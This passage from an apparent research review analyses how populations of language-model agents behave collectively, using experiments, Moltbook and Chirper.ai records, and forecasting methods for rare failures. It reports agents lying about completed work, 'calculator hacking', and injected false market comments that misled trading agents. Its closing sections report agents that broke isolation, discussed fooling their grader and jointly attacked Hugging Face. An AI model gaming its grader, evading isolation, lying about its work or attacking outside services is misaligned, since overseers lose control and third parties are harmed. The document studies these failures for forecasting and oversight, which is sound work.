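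The runs with larger and smaller models also differed in other ways, including the personalities that the prompts gave the agents. Personality affected the results even when model size was constant. In groups of three agents with a capacity of one, all using larger models, overloads ranged from 25 percent of rounds with cautious agents to 89 percent with optimistic ones. Mori and Johnson suggest that similar reasoning synchronised the agents, but the measured correlations in these groups were weak. The optimists asked for the resource about 90 percent of the time, and three agents asking independently at that rate would overload it in 97 percent of rounds. The larger models' failure is therefore clearer evidence of excessive demand than of herding.

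Mori and Johnson also describe *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), in which 20 agents could talk to each other. Attendance hovered slightly above capacity, so neither large overloads nor perfect coordination is inevitable.

### When a better model stops being an advantage

Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, asked how much a stronger model is worth in the minority game when competitors use it too. Suppose the agents on a weaker model lean slightly towards side A and choose it with probability ½ + *e*. An agent on the stronger model notices this and chooses side B with probability *q*. Count A as +1 and B as −1. A weaker agent's average choice is then 2*e*, and a stronger agent's is −(2*q* − 1). If a share *f* of the agents use the stronger model, the average choice in the whole population is

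$$D = 2e(1-f) - (2q-1)f$$

While *D* is positive, A is the crowded side and the stronger agents mostly win. Setting *D* to zero gives the share at which this stops:

$$f^* = \frac{2e}{2e+2q-1}$$

With *e* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.8, *f*\* is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 0.25. An agent gains one point for winning a round and loses one for losing it. In a large population, if fewer than a quarter of the agents use the stronger model, they gain an average of 0.6 points each per round, while the weaker agents lose 0.2. If more than a quarter use it, the outcome depends on whether the stronger agents take account of each other. If they all follow the same rule, side B becomes crowded, and they lose 0.6 points while the weaker agents gain 0.2. If they divide themselves perfectly between the sides, they keep an advantage of 2*e*/*f*, which is 0.4 points when half the agents use the stronger model.

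A pilot used 11 agents, some running Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest running the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each agent saw the last three winning sides and its own recent results. The table compares the stronger agents' measured advantage, in points per round, with three predictions for a group of this size.

| Stronger agents | Measured | One shared rule that opposes the crowd | One shared rule that ignores the crowd | Perfect division |
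|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.10 |
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.02 | −0.05 | +0.23 |
| 3 | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.11 | +0.21 |
| 6 | −0.33 | −0.30 | −0.28 | +0.36 |

The stronger agents' advantage vanished when their share of the group reached about 0.13. The formula had predicted 0.14, using *e* = 0.039 and *q* = 0.737 as estimated from the agents' choices. This agreement is weak evidence for the formula because the prediction has a 95 percent range of 0.07 to 0.25, or from less than one to almost three stronger agents in a group of 11. A lone stronger agent's advantage was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.13, so it may be due to chance.

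The loss with six stronger agents is clearer, and it rules out perfect division. It doesn't show that they were outsmarting the weaker ones, because six of 11 agents are a majority whichever option they choose. When all 11 used the stronger model, each lost 0.40 points per round, compared with 0.26 when all used the weaker model, which is about what they would lose by tossing coins.

Chong and colleagues then gave every agent a private random number each round, which it could use to break ties with its copies. The correlation between stronger agents fell from 0.24 to 0.01 with two of them and from 0.25 to 0.09 with six, but barely changed with three. The stronger agents did not regain their advantage, and the lone agent lost the advantage it had seemed to have.

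The formula suggests that randomness is hard to use well because the amount needed rises with the stronger agents' share of the population, so a fixed rate is too high when they are rare and too low when they are common. With *e* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.8, stronger agents that make up 30 percent of the population must replace at least 22 percent of their choices with coin tosses to stay ahead. At a share of 50 percent, they must replace two thirds. The agents also made little use of the numbers. The obvious rule was to choose A when the number was below one half, but only 58 percent of the stronger agents' choices matched it, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

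### How alike copies and different models are

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured similarity without showing players a history of earlier rounds. They asked 16 language models to name a city, a colour, a letter and so on, and promised a reward only if another player gave a different answer. Two copies of the same model still gave the same answer 27 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for two people.

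Individual models ranged from 11 percent for DeepSeek-R1 to 93 percent for Google's Gemma 3 27B. Copies agreed less when the researchers raised the temperature or told the models to list many answers and pick one at random, but even at extreme temperatures the models did worse than people. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy made little difference. Using different models helped only partly. When the researchers asked for an answer with no reward for matching or differing, two copies agreed 58 percent of the time, two different models 36 percent and two people 14 percent.

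Models can agree often without being correlated, however. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that any measure of excess agreement depends on what the researcher counts as independence and on which models and questions the study includes. Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right or both wrong on 68 percent of questions. But if half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and they answer the other half independently, that figure rises to 76 percent. The extra eight percentage points count as correlation only if the forecaster doesn't know which questions are easy.

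### Traders that react alike

The same issue affects *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated financial markets. The researchers gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios, removed the part of each model's trades that followed the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and correlated the remaining trades between models. Correlations were higher between models that scored better on general tests of ability, while sharing a developer made no significant difference. Averaging over more models could at most halve the variance of the remaining trades, so a market with many of these models would be only about as steady as one with two independent traders.

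The 21 pairs behind the trend with ability come from only seven models, so the significance tests probably overstate the evidence. The remaining trades could also include similar reactions to price trends or analysts' views, which the researchers varied but did not subtract. A forecaster who knew the analysts' views could predict part of this supposedly unpredictable component.

The market simulations show that similarity among agents can make prices either more or less accurate. Ross and colleagues mixed language-model traders with traders that placed random orders. As the share of language models rose, prices followed the true value more closely. Then every agent received eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high and telling it to trade on a lower figure. With these comments, the pricing error in a market of only language models was five to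 seven times as large as with random traders alone. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, only 42 percent of orders moved the price in the right direction, compared with 100 percent when the comments were neutral.

These simulations show that a forecaster needs to know what information the traders share and whether it is accurate. They do not directly test whether better models make markets riskier, because each simulation used a single model.

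### Two roads and one warning

A route-choice experiment shows how averages can mislead. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had 18 GPT-4o agents choose repeatedly between two identical roads. On average about nine took each road, as theory predicts and as people had done in an earlier experiment. But when the agents received the full transcript of past rounds, only about 15 percent were on the less crowded road in a typical round, because most of them were moving back and forth between the roads together. When they received a short summary of the same history, the figure was about 40 percent, as it would be if each agent flipped a fair coin.

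Such swings do not always last. In *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025), all 40 agents took the same route on the first day, but after six days they had settled into a split of 15 and 25, with equal travel times on the two routes. Traffic engineers could have predicted this final split without modelling any agent, using their usual assumption that travel times even out.

In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, adding a one-sentence warning to a traffic tip kept travel times on two roads from evening out. Fifty agents running on GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads, where a trip took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of agents on that road. When a daily tip named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average trip took 64 minutes, close to the minimum of 60. When a warning was added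 that many drivers were expected to see the tip and switch, about 96 percent of the agents took the other road, and the average trip took 95 minutes. An agent on that road could have cut its trip to 26 minutes by switching, but hardly any did, even after 100 rounds.

Let *s* be the share of agents that choose the previously less crowded road. The average travel time is exactly

$$60 + 160\left[\left(\bar{s}-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(s)\right]$$

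where $\bar{s}$ is the average of *s* over the rounds. The warning lowered $\bar{s}$ to 0.04, so the average response accounts for almost all of the lost time. When agents instead saw both roads' travel times from the day before, $\bar{s}$ was 0.69 and the average trip took 71 minutes. The average response then accounted for about six of the 11 extra minutes and variation between rounds for the other five. A forecast based only on the average response would have missed nearly half of the delay.

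Ezaki and colleagues also tested whether responses measured in separate populations predict how a mixed population behaves. If 69 percent of agents that see travel times choose the less crowded road, and 4 percent of warned agents do, then warning about 30 percent of the population should balance the roads. Warning a minority did reduce delays, and the best share to warn was close to the calculated one. But the calculation underestimated the remaining imbalance. With 5 of 20 agents warned, it predicted that the roads' shares would differ from one half by an average of 3 percentage points, but they differed by 14. Including the variation expected from independent random choices raised the prediction only to 9. The agents react to congestion that the whole population creates, so a response measured in one mixture may not hold in another.

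The effect also varied between models. The warning added only about three minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason first cut the average trip under the warning to between 70 and 75 minutes. But agents running the newer GPT-6 Luna at its default level of reasoning crowded onto one road even without the warning and averaged 92 minutes. All the prompts told agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to second-guess the tip.

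Groups of 20 people given the same warning averaged 62 minutes per trip. Some people consistently followed it and others consistently went against it, which may have kept the roads balanced. When five people shared the roads with 15 agents, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. The people's trips averaged 44 minutes, while the agents' trips averaged 80. A forecast that assumed people would behave as they had in all-human groups predicted an imbalance of 35 percentage points, but the actual imbalance was 26.

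### Resources that run out

Overuse can destroy a fishery or a forest, whereas a crowded road is free again the next day. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes a game in which each agent takes either a modest share of a regrowing stock or twice as much. If everyone takes the double share from a full stock, nothing is left to regrow. The researchers asked three language models to write strategies under cooperative or selfish instructions and then turn them into programs. Each program is a complete response function written by the model, so the researchers could run groups of up to 256 agents without querying the models again.

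Smaller groups did much better. With strategies written by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, groups of four did well whatever the mix of instructions, while groups of 64 achieved only half of the possible benefit even when all the strategies were cooperative. Willis and colleagues then simulated users who copy the choice of model and instructions from more successful users. In the long run, groups of four obtained 91 percent of the stock's possible benefit and groups of 64 obtained 15 percent. They suggest that cooperators survive in small groups because some of these groups consist entirely of cooperators. If half the users choose cooperative instructions, one in 16 groups of four is entirely cooperative, but practically no group of 64 is. Agents that consult a language model every round might adapt better than these fixed programs.

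### What a forecast of overload needs

Suppose each of 10,000 assistants has a 50 percent chance of calling a shared service in a given minute, and the service can handle 7,000 calls. If the assistants decide independently, the standard deviation of demand is 50 calls and an overload is practically impossible. If their decisions have a correlation of 0.22, about what Chong and colleagues measured between copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the standard deviation is about 2,350 calls. Average demand is 5,000 calls in both cases, so the average is not enough to estimate the risk of an overload.

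The shares of different models matter because they determine how many pairs of assistants are copies of the same model. If half the assistants switched to a second model whose copies were just as correlated with each other but uncorrelated with copies of the first, the standard deviation would fall to about 1,660. However, the findings of Ross and colleagues suggest that capable models from different companies may be somewhat correlated.

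Capacity, model shares and correlation may not be enough to predict how often overloads occur. If demand follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2,350, it exceeds a capacity of 7,000 calls in about 20 percent of minutes. But the same correlation could come from a shared message that makes 73 percent of assistants call in half of the minutes and 27 percent in the other half, in which case demand exceeds capacity half the time. Raising capacity to 8,000 would eliminate these overloads, but under the bell curve they would still occur in 10 percent of minutes. As with the wording of the false claim, knowing the message and how assistants respond to it would remove nearly all the uncertainty.

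## What records of deployed agents show

In the experiments described so far, agents affected one another because researchers had connected them. Many deployed agents work for a single user and never deal with another agent. Their actions add up independently, so to predict how often a behaviour will occur, a forecaster needs only its rate per action and the number of actions. But the rate is hard to estimate if the behaviour is rare, and the number of actions can change tenfold within months.

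### From a sample to a whole deployment

Suppose a company checks 100,000 agent sessions and finds 30 in which the agent lied about finishing a task. The estimated rate is 0.03 percent, so 10 million sessions should contain about 3,000 such lies. If the sessions are independent, the count of 30 has a standard error of about √30, or 5.5. Two standard errors either side give a range of roughly 1,900 to 4,100 lies in the 10 million sessions. A cause that affects many sessions at once would widen this range.

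If the company finds no lies, the true rate may still be above zero. A behaviour with rate $p$ is absent from $n$ independent sessions with probability $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-pn}$. This probability is 5 percent when $p$ is about $3/n$. A sample of 100,000 sessions with no lies is therefore compatible with a rate as high as 0.003 percent. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives the same limit for samples of this size. At that rate, 10 million sessions would contain about 300 lies.

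An average also doesn't show how the risk is spread over requests. Suppose one request in 100,000 always makes an agent leak a password and the others never do. A test of 1,000 requests will miss the dangerous one 99 percent of the time, and repeating the same 1,000 requests won't help. If every request has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a leak, the average is the same, but repeating any request often enough will reveal the problem.

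### Extrapolating to the most dangerous request

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) got more information from a small test by measuring each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that has produced only harmless answers may still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful one. They usually calculated this chance from the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and sometimes estimated it by repeating the query many times.

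Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. A test of 1,000 queries gives estimates of $Q(100)$ and $Q(1{,}000)$, but the forecaster may need $Q(100{,}000)$. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, suggests how to extend the curve. Jones and colleagues convert each probability $p$ into a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, and assume that the highest scores follow a standard pattern called a Gumbel tail. The score that one query in $n$ exceeds then rises in a straight line with $\ln n$, which means that

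$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-B}$$

The forecaster estimates the constants $C$ and $B$ from the ten highest scores in the test. For example, suppose $Q(100)$ is $10^{-8}$ and $Q(1{,}000)$ is $10^{-6}$. Ten times as many queries shrink the exponent from 8 to 6, a factor of three quarters. Applying the same factor twice more gives exponents of 4.5 for 10,000 queries and about 3.4 for 100,000, so the most dangerous of 100,000 queries should have an elicitation probability of about one in 2,400.

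The same curve also gives the chance that at least one of $n$ queries produces a harmful answer when each is asked once:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-p_i)$$

If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance, the result is 63 percent, although no single query is especially dangerous.

The researchers tested the Gumbel method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Of the forecasts, 72 percent were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the queries, had an average error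 of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the Gumbel method.

A second test more closely resembles a population of agents. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice under any prompt were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. A forecast is most useful when no prompt in the small test made the bad choice more likely than not, and in those cases the errors were 14 points for their forecasts and 18 for the bell curve.

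All these tests drew the small and large sets of queries from the same source. Real users may change what they ask, and attackers look for queries that work. The largest test sets were also tiny compared with the billions of queries that popular models receive.

### Forecasts compared with real use

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared forecasts of OpenAI models' behaviour with their behaviour after release. They took conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the forecast for each kind was the share of replies that showed it.

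The simulation was good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. The researchers could compare it with the company's usual tests, which use prompts chosen to be difficult, on 13 changes by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the usual tests 7 times.

Predicting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat a forecast of no change from the previous model in only 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a forecaster does not know in advance which categories those will be. The researchers finalized these forecasts before they looked at the real rates, though they had updated the method after the model's release.

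The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own real conversations. The rates still differed from those in real use, so the main problem was that the simulation did not reproduce the model's working environment. With a perfect simulation of that environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

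Reproducing the environment is especially difficult for agents, because a tool's response can depend on files and services that have since changed. For coding agents used inside OpenAI, the researchers had a language model imitate the tools. They then had another model pick out the real session from a pair, and it chose the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time when the imitator had little information. The figure rose to 49.5 percent, about the same as guessing, when the imitator could consult the original session, the code, past tool responses and read-only copies of online services.

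Because outsiders have no access to recent private conversations, Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, to forecast the behaviour of five newer OpenAI models. 95 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. But old chats are evidently a poor guide to what agents do with tools. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most typical of agents, such as lying about tools or completed work, the average error was about 37 times as large as for the others. A few extreme misses must account for much of that difference, since so few forecasts were off by more than a factor of 11.

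Rates can also drift without a new model. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category, rates varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next. Their method does not cover the rarest failures either. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

### Lasting patterns and changing totals on Moltbook

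The forecaster also needs to know how active the agents will be in order to turn a rate into a total. De Marzo and colleagues recorded 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments on Moltbook, the discussion site for AI agents, between 27 January and 6 October 2026. By October, after the tenfold fall in weekly active agents, only a few tens of new agents became active each day, but the site still received roughly 10,000 posts a day.

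Activity was heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values were rare but far more common than a bell curve would allow. The simplest heavy tail is a power law, in which the share of items larger than $x$ is proportional to

$$x^{-(\alpha-1)}$$

For comments per post, $\alpha$ was 2.22 among posts with more than 100 comments, so discussions at least ten times as large were about 17 times as rare. For posts per community, $\alpha$ was 1.54, so communities at least ten times as large were only 3.5 times as rare. A power law with $\alpha$ below 2 has no finite average, so the average number of posts per community keeps rising as the sample grows and includes ever larger communities.

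Only 0.5 percent of posts had 100 or more comments, but they accounted for about 62 percent of all comments. More than a third of random samples of 200 posts would include none of these posts and so would greatly underestimate the total number of comments. Spam explains part of this concentration. Bots had left about 10 million comments on 0.8 percent of posts, which De Marzo and colleagues removed before fitting the curves.

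To study how attention fades, they measured how much a discussion grows in half an hour. If $N(t)$ is the number of comments on a post of age $t$ and $\Delta t$ is half an hour, the average growth is

$$\gamma(t) = \left\langle \frac{N(t)}{N(t-\Delta t)} \right\rangle - 1$$

This growth fell in proportion to $t^{-1.23}$, which the researchers describe as close to the 1/*t* pattern known from Twitter. The difference affects predictions of how large a discussion will become. Suppose a one-hour-old discussion is growing at 50 percent an hour. If growth falls exactly as 1/*t*, the discussion will be ten times as large at 100 hours old and will keep growing without limit. With an exponent of 1.23, it will be about four times as large and will never exceed nine times its size at one hour.

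Upvotes on Moltbook grew as the number of comments to the power 0.79, so a discussion with ten times as many comments had only about six times as many upvotes. On Reddit, upvotes are roughly proportional to comments. De Marzo and colleagues found that none of downvotes, the author's standing, the timing of votes or controversial content explained the slower growth on Moltbook.

The decay curve could stay nearly the same from month to month while the population shrank because it describes how a post's comments are spread over time and not how many there are. Suppose $n_s$ posts appear on day $s$, each eventually receives $K$ comments on average, and a share $g(a)$ of those comments arrives when the post is $a$ days old. The number of comments written on day $T$ is then

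$$\sum_{s \le T} n_s\,K\,g(T-s)$$

The similar monthly curves indicate that $g$ was stable, but they give no information about the future values of $n_s$ and $K$. A forecaster can therefore estimate how much of the discussion of today's posts is still to come, but needs other information to predict how busy the site will be next month.

The shapes of some distributions also changed. During the launch, a power law with an exponent of about 2.0 fitted the sizes of the largest discussions well. Over all eight months, a better fit was a lognormal distribution, in which the largest values are rarer. Extrapolating from the launch would therefore have predicted too many very large discussions.

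### Instructions that changed the totals

Much of the activity on Moltbook follows a checklist that agents download from the site, by default every 30 minutes. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) used archived copies of the site's instruction files to identify six changes in the first 40 days and compared activity before and after each one. Large shifts in activity followed four of the changes.

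| Change in the instructions | What they measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on an agent's first 24 hours | First-day actions per new agent | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| Ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the main community | Cryptocurrency posts there per day | 24,055 | 4,167 |
| Maths puzzle for new posts and looser rules on following others | Posts per day | 12,176 | 31,629 |
| New checklist, including advice not to post merely because time has passed | Posts per day | 33,868 | 17,616 |

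The limits on new agents are the clearest case, because they directly capped the behaviour that fell. The evidence that the ban on cryptocurrency promotion had an effect is much weaker. Cryptocurrency's share of posts in the main community fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 percent, which implies that other posts there fell by almost 80 percent, so something else must have reduced activity at the same time. The evidence for the new checklist covers only the four days after the change, and none of these comparisons includes a group of agents that kept the old instructions.

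Even so, the changes suggest that one file can shift a population's totals, as a model update can. The site's operator could have tested the new checklist on a few agents first, but could not have used the results to predict how many owners would keep their agents running. Of the agents with at least five actions, 92.7 percent had been silent for more than two days when the 40-day record ended, though some may only have paused.

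Zerhoudi and colleagues also argue that agents commented so much and voted so little because commenting was a step on the checklist, while upvoting was at first only a recommendation elsewhere. But when the new checklist told agents to upvote posts and comments they enjoyed, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4 to 4.8 percent. A general reluctance to vote would also not explain the exponent of 0.79, because it would reduce upvotes in small and large discussions alike.

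### Agents, scripts and their owners

The people behind Moltbook's registered accounts controlled an average of 88 accounts each, so some of these statistics may reflect human decisions. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to identify human influence from the timing of posts. Agents check the site on a schedule, so Li reasoned that an autonomous agent would post at regular intervals and that a person's prompts would disrupt them.

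Li scored each account by dividing the standard deviation of the intervals between its posts by the average interval. An account that posts every four hours scores 0, while one with intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which also average four hours, scores 1.3. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classified the 15.3 percent that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 percent that scored above 1 as human-influenced.

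But irregular timing is weak evidence of a human. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active accounts still running in March had irregular timing. Their median intervals were under four minutes and often under one minute, which suggests automation. An agent that writes several messages in a minute and then waits for hours will look irregular even without human help. These accounts were unusually active, and the intervals included comments, which Li left out, so the results do not show how many of Li's classifications were wrong.

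Li's main check used a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log every agent in again. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. But this may show only that the owners of irregular accounts logged them in sooner.

Li's evidence of coordinated accounts is stronger. Four accounts wrote 32 percent of the comments in the early data, almost all on 5 February. When several of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Their share of comments later fell to 0.5 percent. An average from that week would therefore be strongly influenced by a few scripts that soon stopped running.

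Whether a person or an agent chose to write a post may not matter for forecasting Moltbook itself, because the agents' owners are part of the system. It matters more when applying Moltbook's patterns to agents that companies run without such owners.

Incomplete data can also distort measurements of how agents interact. Li found that 1.1 percent of the links between commenters and authors were mutual, while Zerhoudi and colleagues found 3.3 percent. Li had full records for only 11.6 percent of comments. If a random sample keeps each one-way link with a probability of one in ten, it keeps both links in only one in a hundred mutual pairs, so mutual links appear one-tenth as common as they are. Li's sample was not random and covered a shorter period, so missing records may explain only part of the difference. Still, a random sample that gives a good estimate of how often single agents misbehave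 can be badly wrong about which agents interact with each other.

### A year on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai is an older site similar to X whose users are all language-model agents. Its records offer a test of whether an agent's contacts help predict its behaviour outside an experiment. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million English posts by 32,000 agents from April 2023 to May 2024. Most agents start with a personality description, and all of them remember their earlier posts and choose whether to post, reply, like or follow.

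The researchers trained a small language model to predict whether an agent leaned liberal or conservative. Given only the agent's description, the model scored 64 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Adding the posts and leanings of the agent's contacts raised the score by only 5 points, to 69. The same information raised the score from 80 to 83 for predicting whether an agent's posts about humans were positive or negative.

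These gains do not prove that agents influenced each other. Agents were already 1.9 times as likely to follow accounts similar to their own. Connected agents also became more alike over the year, but a shared drift towards opinions the language model tends to produce, as in the opinion experiments, could have the same effect. Comparing connected and unconnected pairs over the same months would help distinguish influence from this shared drift. Hashemi and Macy call the study descriptive, not causal.

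The number of contacts per agent was heavy-tailed, but more agents than expected had 10 to 25 contacts. A smooth curve would miss this surplus, which could affect forecasts of sharing because Baumann and Starnini found that an agent's response depends on how many contacts it has.

The English posts were also only part of the site. For *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) collected data on about 70,000 agents and more than 140 million posts from nearly the same year, before filtering. They note that the agents ran on several language models, so a change in the mix of models could alter the site's statistics even if the agents' descriptions stayed the same.

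### Why a heavy tail does not reveal its cause

Several mechanisms can produce similar heavy tails. Agents may prefer pages that are already popular, they may respond to whatever was active most recently, or each discussion may grow by a random percentage every hour. The shape of the tail is rarely enough to tell these mechanisms apart, but each would lead the population to react differently to an intervention.

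In June 2026, a group of AI agents used a small public wiki to help each other with a test. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) studies 1,201 usernames, which correspond roughly to agents. An agent could find a page only by guessing its name or using a list of the latest edits. The record shows what each agent could have seen before it wrote, so researchers could separate popularity from recency.

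A page that accounted for a fifth of the last 100 edits attracted about a fifth of the agents that chose an existing page from the list. Among pages with similar numbers of previous writers, one with ten entries on the list was about eight times as likely to attract an agent as one with a single entry. Among pages with similar numbers of entries, having a few previous writers roughly doubled a page's chances, but 50 gave no further advantage.

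The researchers built a simple model of this. Whenever an agent switches pages, it creates a new one with a probability of 26 percent, the rate in the record, and otherwise picks a random entry from the last 100 edits.

| Agents that wrote on a page | Share of pages in the model | Share of pages on the wiki |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 | 19% | 21% |
| At least 10 | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| At least 20 | 2.8% | 3.1% |
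| At least 40 | 0.5% | 0.7% |

This is a measured-response model built from records instead of queries. The researchers did not adjust it to match page sizes, although they gave each simulated agent the same number of edits and pages as a real one. A similar model of how agents chose usernames is weaker evidence because the researchers set its only free parameter to match the two figures it reproduced, the number of different name parts and the frequency of the most common one. Neither model has yet forecast a new episode.

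Agents also copied each other's wording. For a choice between two forms A and B, the researchers fitted the response function

$$P(A \mid \rho) = \mu_A + (1-\mu_A-\mu_B)\,\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the share of form A among the examples on the page, $\mu_A$ is the probability of writing A when the page shows only B, and $\mu_B$ is the reverse. If $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ were both zero, agents would on average reproduce whatever mixture they saw. Otherwise their own habits pull the mixture towards a share of $\mu_A/(\mu_A+\mu_B)$. The sum of the two probabilities averaged 0.28 for habits such as capital letters, but only 0.09 for terms that the agents had invented on the wiki. A forecaster could therefore predict much of the agents' typography by testing the language model alone, while the success of an invented term depended mainly on who had used it first.

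If agents choose pages by recency, as they did here, deleting old pages that many agents have used should hardly affect where newcomers write. Filling the list of latest edits with other pages should divert most newcomers. If agents chose pages by popularity instead, deleting the old pages would affect newcomers much more, even though the distribution of page sizes might have looked the same before the deletion.

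## How misbehaviour spreads among agents

The agents on the public wiki copied each other's page choices and wording. A more serious case came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks joined each other in attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

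OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and had mistakenly given many of them impossible tasks. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help on a board that other agents could see, and dozens of agents were soon posting there. Most of the discussion turned to how to fool the program that the agents expected to grade them. On 11 July, after one agent reported a breakthrough against Hugging Face, the share of the board's active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent within hours.

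That joining rate depends heavily on which agents are counted. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined. The rate falls to 58 percent among all agents that ever used the board, and probably to less than 10 percent among all agents that OpenAI launched. A forecaster who applied the first figure to the whole population would have predicted an attack many times larger than the one that occurred. Most agents never reached the board, which limited the attack much more than any reluctance to join did.

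### What the totals could have shown

Because the agents should not have been communicating, a single message justified an alarm. Predicting how far the board would grow was much harder. METR counted 53 agents that had posted within three hours of the first message and 76 within six. The number had doubled about every half hour over the first three hours, and at that rate it would have reached 2,800 by the sixth. A forecaster who waited for the second count and fitted the S-shaped curve of the simple epidemic equation would have predicted a plateau of about 76 agents, a sixteenth of the eventual total.

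Message volume would also have been misleading. Agents posted about 400 messages an hour in the first three hours and about 250 an hour in the next three, so the board seemed to be getting quieter, but the average over the following days was above 500. The subject of the messages was more informative, because by 10 July, a day before the attack took off, most of them were about ways to fool the grading. The joining rate would have revealed the attack only after it had begun.

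Heavy traffic had exposed an earlier episode. On 4 July, agents used a shared software repository so heavily that they caused an outage. OpenAI investigated and switched to a fresh repository, which erased the messages agents had left in the old one. New test runs began on the evening of 7 July, and agents were communicating again within about 20 hours. A forecast that treated the deletion as the end of the outbreak would soon have been wrong.

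METR's charts show activity on the board rising and falling over five days, but fitting an epidemic model to them would be a mistake. OpenAI started further batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, so part of the growth came from new arrivals. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment for unknown reasons, including all 11 that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators. The decline that followed was therefore not a recovery in the epidemic sense. METR also had to reconstruct the times of individual actions, usually to within minutes but occasionally with errors of hours. A usable growth curve would require knowing how many agents were running each hour and how many of those had seen the board.

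### Mutation, contagion and recovery

Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent have proposed an epidemic explanation for incidents like this one, with three processes (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026, *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*). In a mutation, an agent on a legitimate task starts doing something prohibited without having seen another agent do it. In contagion, a second agent receives the first one's messages or unfinished work and carries on in the same way. In recovery, an affected agent corrects itself or an operator stops or resets it. A recovered agent can be affected again, because only the text it works from has changed, not the language model.

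Let $p$ be the probability that an agent deviates at any one decision. As with the rare failures described earlier, the chance of at least one case in $M$ independent decisions is $1-(1-p)^M$, which is 95 percent for 300,000 decisions with $p$ at one in 100,000. What happens next depends on the reproduction number:

$$R = d\,q, \qquad d = \frac{\lambda}{\gamma}$$

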